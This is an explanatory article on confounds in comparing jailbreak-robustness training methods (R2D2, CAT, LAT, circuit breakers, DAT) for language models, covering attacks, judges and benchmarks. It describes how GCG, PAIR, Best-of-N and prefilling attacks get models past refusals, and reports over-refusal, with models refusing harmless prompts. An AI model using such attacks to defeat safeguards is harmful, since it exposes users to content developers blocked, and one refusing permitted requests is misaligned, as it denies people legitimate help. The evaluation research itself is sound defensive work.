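# Confounds in comparing adversarial and robustness training methods for language models

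## Background: jailbreaks, robustness training and attack success rates

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer its developer trained it to refuse. Robustness training is further training meant to keep the model refusing under such attacks. Researchers have proposed many robustness training methods and usually rank them by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. A lower rate may result from a better method, but also from a weaker attack, a grader that counts fewer answers as harmful, or a model that was harder to break from the start. Such a difference between the compared models or their tests is a confound if it could explain the result in place of the training method.

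### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and without further training it will follow malicious instructions about as readily as harmless ones. Developers then fine-tune it. They collect requests together with the answers they would like to see, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) until those answers become more probable. Refusals enter this process as ordinary examples, each one a harmful request with a polite "no" after it. In symbols, training minimises

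$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here x is a request, y the desired answer and y_t the answer's t-th token, a word or piece of a word. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to y_t given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. The dataset D mixes normal instructions with harmful requests paired with refusals. The formula is the same for refusals as for other answers, so the model learns to imitate both in the same way.

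Models can learn to refuse toxic prompts from a small number of refusal examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use tools, uses a set that is smaller still in absolute terms: 80 harmful requests paired with eight stock refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. Training makes three passes over this set.

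Some developers also teach models to refuse by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and others by training on written reasoning that justifies refusing. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared both approaches with plain fine-tuning on three models. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general capability, and could be corrected with small edits, but no method met all three goals.

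Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the model learning to associate refusal with the wording of harmful requests, including wording that is harmless in itself.

### Why developers train further

Ordinary refusal training works well against direct requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave 388 harmful instructions to several commercial models. Asked directly, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0% and Claude 2 with none. The researchers then added text strings found by automated search using other, openly available models, and counted an attack as successful if any of the strings worked for a given instruction. The rates rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5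 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only to 2.1% for Claude 2.

A developer can respond by putting filters around the model or by changing the model itself. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning among the most common defences. Fine-tuning builds resistance into the weights and adds almost no computation to each answer, but every model needs its own round of training, which takes data, computation and expertise. Robustness training is a defence of this kind, and its methods differ considerably in what they change inside the model.

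### Three kinds of attack

Attacks differ in the access to the model they require. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that Zou and colleagues used, is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to look for a suffix that makes a compliant answer likely. The gradients show how small changes to the input would shift the output probabilities. The search takes a lot of computation. With the default settings, each request requires 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) and 500 backward passes (gradient calculations), according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

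Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) works without access to the target model's weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using the target's replies to revise each attempt. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) limited PAIR to 90 queries per request.

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes random changes to the text of a request, such as altered capitalisation, and resubmits it until the model complies or the attempts run out. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 requests when they submitted each one once, unaltered, and with 78% when they allowed up to 10,000 altered copies of each. When they resubmitted a successful copy, it worked again only about 20% of the time. Even when a refusal is the most likely response to a request,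 the model may sometimes comply.

### One request from start to finish

The harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) include one for a business model for a fake charity that enriches its founder. Suppose a model refuses this request when asked directly, and a researcher wants to know whether PAIR can get past the refusal.

The researcher gives the attack's rewritten request to the target model and chooses how the model generates its response. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) have the model pick the most probable token every time and let it write 512 tokens. They fixed the length because they had found that it could change the ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-based grading of earlier papers.

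A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another language model, then decides whether the response is a successful attack. In the simplest case, it outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure. Xu and colleagues give the judge the response and the original request, but not the rewritten request, because the rewriting may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

Under the HarmBench criteria, the judge counts a plan for a fake charity as a successful attack even if the plan would never work, because the model clearly tried. Mazeika and colleagues want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. A plan with a warning attached also counts, but a general discussion of charity fraud does not.

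*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to whether the attacker got anything useful. Its judge gives a refusal zero and rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, then rescales both ratings to 0–1 and averages them. If the unworkable plan gets a 3 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness, these become 0.5 and 0.25, and the score is 0.375. A researcher who counts only scores above 0.5 as successes would record a failure, although the same response counted as a success under the HarmBench criteria.

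The oldest automatic judge is much simpler. It records a success whenever a response contains none of the phrases on a list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints a list that includes apologies but also the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a complete plan for the fake charity would count as a refusal if it mentioned that the scheme was illegal. Keyword judges can also greatly overcount successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages, and a keyword judge recorded 144 successes in 150 cases where a language-model judge recorded 4. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

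The researcher repeats all this for every request in the test set and takes the average. With n requests, where q_i is the i-th request, y_i the response to the attacked version of it and J the judge's verdict,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i).$$

If 23 of 100 requests end with a score of 1, meaning the attack succeeded, the attack success rate (ASR) is 23%. This is the simplest form, with one response per request. Attacks that collect many responses per request also need a rule for combining the scores. Commonly, the request counts as a success if at least one response does.

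### Where the requests come from

Most papers draw their requests from a few public collections. Four of these test whether a model can be made to do harm, and one mainly tests whether it refuses too much.

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built alongside GCG, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and a set of harmful instructions. They give the number of instructions as 500; Souly and colleagues count 520, of which 24 ask how to make a bomb.
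- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that involve an image, with 100 of the total set aside for developing attacks and defences.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, and comes with the scoring judge described above.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

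XSTest matters to a ranking of defences because a model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero but, as Röttger and colleagues point out, would be useless.

### Why images were easier to compare

Research on adversarial attacks began well before chat models, largely with image classifiers, and there it had a convenience that language lacks. An image is a grid of numbers, and the attacker makes small changes to them so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers settled on standard limits for those changes. Under one common limit, no value may move by more than 8/255 of its full range, or

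$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \frac{8}{255},$$

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Anyone who claims a robust classifier under this limit is making a claim about the same set of altered images as everyone else. Somebody with a better attack can search the same set and show that the claim was wrong.

Beyer and colleagues recall that many image defences were broken soon after their release, so the shared limit did not guarantee a good evaluation. But it gave everyone the same measure of difficulty, which made it possible to catch bad evaluations.

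Beyer and colleagues find no consensus on how to define the difficulty of breaking a language model. A jailbreak does not have to stay close to the original request, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the attacker's possible inputs as unbounded. In practice, researchers run a collection of existing attacks and call a model more robust if it breaks less often or takes more iterations to break. A successful attack is also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, whose test images have correct labels. When Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench, they noted that the field had no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

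### How a confound can produce a ranking

Few evaluation standards existed, so research groups chose their own set-ups. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine in earlier papers on automated attacks, and concluded that one could not meaningfully compare results across them.

A defence that ends with a lower ASR has not necessarily reduced the ASR by more. Suppose one laboratory applies its defence to model P, and an attack's ASR falls from 15% to 10% under a strict judge. Another laboratory applies a different defence to model Q, and the same attack's ASR falls from 80% to 30% under a keyword judge. If the laboratories report only the final rates, the first defence appears three times as good, even though it lowered the ASR by 5 percentage points and the second lowered it by 50.

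That does not make the second defence better, either. The first had little left to remove, and some of the second's gain might not be real if its training taught the model to apologise before complying and the keyword judge counted the apology as a refusal. The difference in base models (the already trained models that the laboratories started from) and the difference in judges are both confounds, and their effects cannot be separated from the effect of the training using the 10% and 30% figures alone. Separating them requires applying both defences to the same base model and grading the results with the same judge.

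Even careful published comparisons can be confounded. Mazeika and colleagues used the GCG attack to test R2D2, their own robustness training method. Their R2D2 model had an attack success rate of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The same judge scored every model, but the base models differed. R2D2 started from Mistral 7B, which another company had trained on other data, and the Llama models had been through Meta's own safety training. The gap between 30.2% and 5.9% is therefore weak evidence of how well R2D2 works as a method.

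The comparison with the chat model Zephyr 7B is a better guide, because both models descend from Mistral 7B. The R2D2 model did better than Zephyr against every attack tried, but the size of the improvement depended on the attack. R2D2 generates GCG attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them, so the 5.9% attack success rate was measured on a kind of attack the model had already seen. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently, such as PAIR.

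## The training methods and what each one changes

R2D2 was one of several robustness training methods that appeared in 2024, and researchers still use most of them as baselines in 2026. Nearly all of them adapt a design from research on image classifiers, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

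Here x is an input, y its correct label and f_θ the model with weights θ. The attacker chooses a change δ from the allowed set T(x) and adds it to the input. The inner maximisation finds the change that raises the loss 𝓛 the most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right label. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the attacked inputs.

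Someone attacking a classifier can often settle for any wrong label, but a jailbreaker wants a harmful answer to a particular request. Methods for language models therefore usually give the inner search a target ŷ, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and look for the change that makes the target most likely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

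The outer update then uses the attacked request together with a safe answer y, usually a refusal:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} + \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\Big] + \lambda\, \underbrace{R(\theta)}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The toward term makes the refusal more likely, and the away term makes the harmful answer less likely. A model could satisfy both by refusing everything, so the retain term R, weighted by λ, discourages this, usually by training the model on ordinary conversations, called retain data.

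This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker's loss depends only on the harmful answer, while the outer update's loss also depends on the refusal. But the name remains in use, and the three parts (an attack, an update and a retain term) are convenient for comparing methods.

### Refusal training on ready-made attacks

The simplest approach fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of successful jailbreaks, with no inner search for new ones. A developer pairs each jailbreak with a refusal and trains with the ordinary loss from the previous section, using the attack prompts as the requests. These prompts worked against the model as it was at the start, or against some other model, and nothing checks whether new attacks work against the model as it changes. Xhonneux and colleagues regard this as data augmentation rather than a rival to their own method, because the two could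 be combined.

### R2D2: searching for suffixes during training

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, puts GCG inside the training loop. This is expensive: Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. They saved time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them a little at a time. Each training iteration has four steps:

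1. Draw 8 attacks from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each, against the current weights.
3. Compute the toward and away losses on the improved attacks, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations.
4. Update the weights on the sum of the three losses.

Every 50 iterations, the procedure resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. With these settings, an average attack gets about 11 GCG steps between resets, whereas a full GCG attack with default settings takes 500. Carrying attacks over from one iteration to the next compensates for the smaller number of steps.

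The toward loss trains the model to give one fixed refusal. The away loss has a slightly different form from the one above:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)\big).$$

Mazeika and colleagues ran R2D2 for 500 iterations on Mistral 7B, starting from the pretrained model rather than a chat model. The model therefore had to learn to hold a conversation and to resist attacks in the same run.

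R2D2's results depend heavily on the number of training steps, so two papers that test it may not be comparable if they stop training at different points. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained R2D2 on pretrained Mistral 7B and tested it during training with a fixed set of GCG attacks. At steps 50 and 100, no attack succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt in XSTest. By step 500, it refused only 22.8% of the safe prompts, and the attack success rate had risen to 25.0%.

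When Lan and colleagues generated new GCG attacks against the step-500 model, 61.3% succeeded, compared with the 5.9% given earlier for the original model, also after 500 steps. One possible reason is that the 2026 version used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. I would not attribute the whole gap to LoRA, though, because the two groups ran separate training and attack pipelines.

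### CAT and CAPO: perturbing the embeddings

GCG is slow because text is discrete. An attacker can't move a word 1% of the way towards another word, so GCG has to try many replacements. But inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, attacks the embeddings directly.

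For a prompt with tokens v₁ to v_n and embeddings E(v₁) to E(v_n), the attacked input is

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \dots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The limit ε is a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings, for instance 0.05 for Mistral 7B. CAT starts the search at a small or zero change and takes 10 steps, each of which moves δ in the direction that makes the harmful target more likely:

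$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{t})\big).$$

This makes an attack take far less compute than in R2D2, but the altered embeddings generally don't match any token, so nobody could type the attack into a chat window. CAT therefore relies on the assumption that a model which resists these artificial inputs will also resist real ones. Some evidence supports this. In a small set of Gemma models, loss under the continuous attack and loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. These were all versions of one model trained with one method, so the correlation may well be weaker for other models or methods.

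CAT also uses the plain away loss, log p(ŷ), in place of R2D2's version. The difference matters once the harmful answer is already unlikely. If an update lowers that answer's probability from 1% to 0.01%, R2D2's away loss falls by only about 0.01 and then has almost no further to fall. CAT's falls by 4.6, and keeps falling for as long as the probability does. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT's term tended to dominate training, and that models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off beyond which the term has almost no effect. They also tried R2D2's version in CAT, but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful.

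For the retain term, CAT uses UltraChat, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The same paper introduced a second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which needs no retain data. CAPO compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model that sees the request without the attack:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{CAPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

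The number h measures how much more the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did. With β = 0.25, the loss is smallest at h = 2, where the odds in favour of refusing are about 7.4 times (e²) those of the original model. The loss rises again above h = 2, so CAPO has a built-in stopping point, whereas CAT needs cut-offs and retain data to keep it from going too far.

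Anyone rerunning CAT has to choose ε for two of the base models, Gemma and Phi-3-mini, because the main text gives 0.1 and the appendix gives 0.3. The larger value allows perturbations three times as large, so the model trains against a rather different attack.

### Latent adversarial training: perturbing the hidden activations

A language model passes its embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from and adds to a running set of vectors, the residual stream, and the values in it are the model's hidden or latent activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks these. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a lower part f, which turns text into activations, and an upper part g, which turns activations into output. The attacker acts between the two:

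$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y\big).$$

This is the targeted form of LAT. In the older, untargeted form, the attack is optimized only to make the desired answer less likely, not to produce a particular harmful answer. It did about as well as the targeted form against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

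Embedding and latent attacks both add numbers to vectors inside the model, but at different points. CAT changes the vectors before the first layer and the rest of the network runs normally, so the attacker can only reach internal states that some set of input vectors would produce. LAT can change the state at layer 16 directly, even to one that no input would produce. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there gets closer to the circuitry behind the unwanted behaviour. However, some of the training may go into defending against states that no jailbreak can cause.

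The jailbreak experiments attacked four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30), each with its own limit on δ. The attacker changed only the prompt positions and optimised the whole refusal loss with the labels swapped, making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. CAT's attacker only makes the harmful answer more likely.

The main defence that Sheshadri and colleagues tested combined refusal training, an embedding attack like the one in CAT, and the latent attack. Comparing "CAT" with "LAT" is therefore closer to comparing an embedding attack with an embedding attack plus a latent one. The two papers also used different data.

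It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the inner attack, because training without it had different effects in two studies. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with CAPO's type of loss but no attack, and GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. With even a single-step attack, it fell by 62.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with toward and away losses but no attack, which cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9% but raised PAIR's from 8.9% to 14.3%. Adding the embedding and latent attacks lowered GCG's rate to 0.9% and PAIR's to 3.3%.

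The inner attack helped in both papers, but on Llama 3 most of the gain in robustness to GCG came from plain refusal training. The experiments differ in base model, loss, data and judge, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

### Refusal feature adversarial training: removing one direction

LAT searches for a new perturbation for each prompt, but refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) skips this search. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that different jailbreaks work by removing the same dimension, the "refusal feature", from the residual stream. If that is right, a trainer can imitate all of these jailbreaks by removing the refusal feature directly.

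A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over harmful requests, average them over harmless ones, and subtract. Call the result r, and r̂ the same vector scaled to length 1. Removing the direction from an activation h gives

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r .$$

ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal feature has been removed from its activations. It replaces the inner search in the general form above with a single subtraction, which takes little compute. However, the method depends heavily on the claim that jailbreaks share one mechanism. An attack that succeeds without altering the refusal feature would be outside what the model trained on.

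The refusal direction can also move to a different layer during training. Lan and colleagues tracked which direction best controlled refusal in their R2D2 run, and found it in a late layer up to step 100 and in an early layer afterwards. They studied only one model with one random seed, and used R2D2 rather than ReFAT, but the result suggests that a direction measured once at the start may not stay the right one to remove.

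### Circuit breakers: disrupting the harmful answer

Circuit breakers divert the model's internal states whenever it starts to process harmful content, whereas the methods so far all teach the model to refuse under attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains this behavior without an inner attack, using a technique called representation rerouting.

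It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one with LoRA matrices to train. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. There are two losses:

$$L_s = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\cos(\operatorname{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\ \operatorname{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \big\|\operatorname{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \operatorname{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

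The text x_s comes from a set of harmful requests and answers, and x_r comes from the retain data. The cosine is 1 when the two copies' activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so minimising L_s turns the trained copy's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so turning the activations past perpendicular doesn't reduce L_s further. L_r keeps the activations on retain data where they were.

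The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the two weights change over the T training steps:

$$c_s = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

For Llama 3 8B, α was 10 and T was 150, so training began with a weight of 10 on disruption and 0 on retention, and ended with 5 on each. Zou and colleagues also tried other targets, such as pushing the activations towards a random vector, but some versions failed to converge and another was less robust.

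Neither loss contains a refusal. The toward loss in R2D2 or CAT trains the model to produce specific words, while L_s only pushes the model away from an internal direction without specifying an output, so the output may be gibberish. For this reason, Zou and colleagues measured how often their models refused harmless requests by looking for refusal phrases and also checking the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is. A keyword judge like the one described in the previous section would count gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no apology.

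The two approaches also act at different points in a response. Refusal training mostly affects how the model begins its answer. Representation rerouting also trains on the text of harmful answers, and is meant to work after an attack has got past the refusal. For models that refuse well, such as Llama 3, Zou and colleagues removed the request from harmful examples and kept only the answer, because the request would have triggered the existing refusal and hidden the states they wanted to disrupt.

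Circuit breakers should help against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. On Mistral 7B, prefilling succeeded 4.9% of the time against circuit breakers, compared with 46.9% against R2D2. This fits the expectation but doesn't prove that the training method explains the difference, because the two methods started from different models. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, but used the released R2D2 model, which was trained from a pretrained one. Some later attacks also succeeded much more often against circuit breakers than the attacks in the original tests.

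### MixAT and DAT: changing the prompts as well

CAT moves the embeddings of its training prompts only a short distance. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained this way can still comply with a harmful request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Such a request may be far from every training prompt.

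MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines continuous and discrete attacks during training, so the model has to resist both small changes to its embeddings and reworded prompts. In the general form, this enlarges the set T(x) but doesn't change the purpose of the outer update. MixAT-GCG, the variant that Hu and colleagues used as a baseline, takes its discrete attacks from GCG.

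Distributional adversarial training (DAT), Hu and colleagues' own method, gets its new prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at producing an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion model learns prompts and answers together and can fill in either one. DAT fixes a harmful answer and has the diffusion model fill in prompts that could have led to it. The procedure is:

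1. Take a harmful answer for each behaviour in HarmBench's training split.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for that answer with LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model.
3. Try the prompts on the model that is to be trained, score the responses with the StrongREJECT judge, and keep the best 16 per behaviour, or 1,600 in all.
4. Run CAT on these prompts.

In symbols, with ŷ again the harmful answer and y the refusal,

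$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid \hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from the original model's. This term rewards the model for behaving as it did before, whereas CAT's retain term rewards matching the answers in UltraChat.

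Hu and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that really go with harmful answers, and R_diff the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and the two prompt distributions differ by at most η on average, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\eta .$$

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The theorem is correct, but we can't conclude much from it about DAT as trained. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the loss stays between −M and M only if someone clips it, and Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs. Keeping the best 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution that the theorem is about. The whole result also depends on η, which is unknown.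 The experiments are much better evidence. DAT did better than the other defences when a request counted as broken if any one of five attacks succeeded.

### One name, several versions

Hu and colleagues' comparison uses a modified version of the 2024 CAT. They replaced its retain loss with the KL term, dropped the cut-offs, and removed the effective limit on ε, so only the number of steps limits the attacker. They made the same changes to DAT, which is fair, but their results for this baseline may not apply to CAT as first published.

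R2D2 has had even more versions. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the released model, which was trained from pretrained Mistral 7B, with CAT applied to the finished chat model Zephyr 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained R2D2 on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already been through safety training. The 2026 LoRA version is the third. Retraining on a shared base model removes one confound, but it tests a version that the original developers never tuned.

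The methods also differ in which parameters they train and in the precision at which they store the model during training. CAT and CAPO put LoRA matrices on every linear layer and store the model at 4-bit precision. DAT trains without this reduced precision. Circuit breakers put LoRA matrices only on layers 0 to 20.

Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper uses three 2024 methods, CAT, LAT and circuit breakers, as baselines, along with MixAT from 2025. R2D2, another 2024 method, is the main subject of Lan and colleagues' 2026 study. The table gives the original set-up of six methods. No two of them differ only in the inner attack. Even CAT and CAPO, which come from the same paper and share an attack, differ in their loss and their retain data.

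| Method | Original base models | Harmful data | Retain data | Inner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (2024) | Mistral 7B, pretrained only | Pool of 180 attacks, partly reset every 50 steps | UltraChat | GCG on the text, 5 steps per update |
| CAT (2024) | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B, all instruction-tuned | HarmBench's adversarial training data | UltraChat | Embeddings, 10 steps |
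| CAPO (2024) | Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, instruction-tuned | HarmBench's adversarial training data | None | Embeddings, 10 steps |
| LAT (2024) | Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Model-written requests based on AdvBench, with model-written answers | UltraChat | Embeddings, and activations at four layers |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Model-written harmful requests and answers | UltraChat and XSTest, plus refusals for Llama 3 | None |
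| DAT (2026) | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 1,600 diffusion-written prompts for HarmBench behaviours | UltraChat | Embeddings, 20 or 40 steps |

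## What it means to say that one method beats another

Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of requests against a model trained with method A and on 20% against a model trained with method B. One might conclude that the first model is more robust than the second. This is a checkpoint claim, because it concerns two particular sets of trained weights, or checkpoints. The bolder conclusion that method A produces more robust models than method B is a method claim, which also covers models that nobody has trained yet. The checkpoint claim is enough for a company choosing between the two finished models, but a company that plans to train its own model needs the method claim.

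### A better model from a method that was no better

In one clear case from research on image classifiers, the checkpoint claim was true and the method claim was false. Standard adversarial training generates attacks by projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. In 2019, another method, called TRADES, appeared to do much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the published TRADES model misclassified 43.4% of attacked images, while a model trained with PGD misclassified 51.4% at the end of its training.

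Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested the PGD model throughout training instead of only at the end. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the model misclassified 43.2% of attacked images, and further training made it worse. TRADES also got worse with further training, and its error on attacked images rose to 50.6% by the end.

The published TRADES model was more robust than the fully trained PGD model, but nearly all of the gap came from stopping TRADES early. If both methods stop at their best checkpoint, or both run to the end, they differ by less than one percentage point.

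Two models trained with the same method can also differ by chance. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same text-labelling network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They assigned half the models to "approach A" and half to a second, identical approach, then compared models from the two halves. Depending on the task, between 10.7% and 34.5% of the comparisons gave a statistically significant difference, where they had expected 5%. They did not blame the significance test, which checks only whether one model would beat the other on more data of the same kind. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the better model came from a better method.

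A method claim therefore needs a quantity that does not depend on one lucky run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, use the average over random seeds,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{S}[L(S)],$$

where S is the seed that fixes the random choices in training and L(S) is the performance of the resulting model. They retrained the language model BERT 25 times. On most tasks the original BERT fell within the range of the new models, but it beat all 25 on one task and lost to all 25 on another. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this.

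### The premises

A benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with some assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare these to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to close the route. To get from 10% and 20% to the claim that model A is the more robust of the two, and no worse in other respects, one has to assume that:

1. Both rates estimate the same quantity. They do not if one counts single responses and the other counts a success in any of 50 responses.
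2. The attacks were about equally strong against each model. An attack developed on model B may fail on model A just because it fits A badly.
3. The judge makes the same kinds of errors, equally often, on both models' responses.
4. Both models remain equally useful. Refusing every request is an easy way to reach 0%.
5. Neither model trained on the test, whether on its requests or on its attacks.
6. The gap exceeds chance. With 100 independent requests per model, the gap between 10% and 20% is only about two standard errors, which is borderline.

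The claim that one method beats another requires all of these, and it also requires that the gap did not come from differences in base model, training data, compute or tuning effort.

A false premise weakens the argument, but the conclusion may still be true, and the direction of the error matters. If model A faced a stronger attack than model B and still failed less often, the mismatch strengthens the case for A. The comparison is hard to interpret when it has several errors of unknown size, some favouring A and some favouring B.

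König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat method claims as claims about cause and effect. They call everything a developer controls in training the recipe, ψ, and define the effect of a change a on an outcome y as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi].$$

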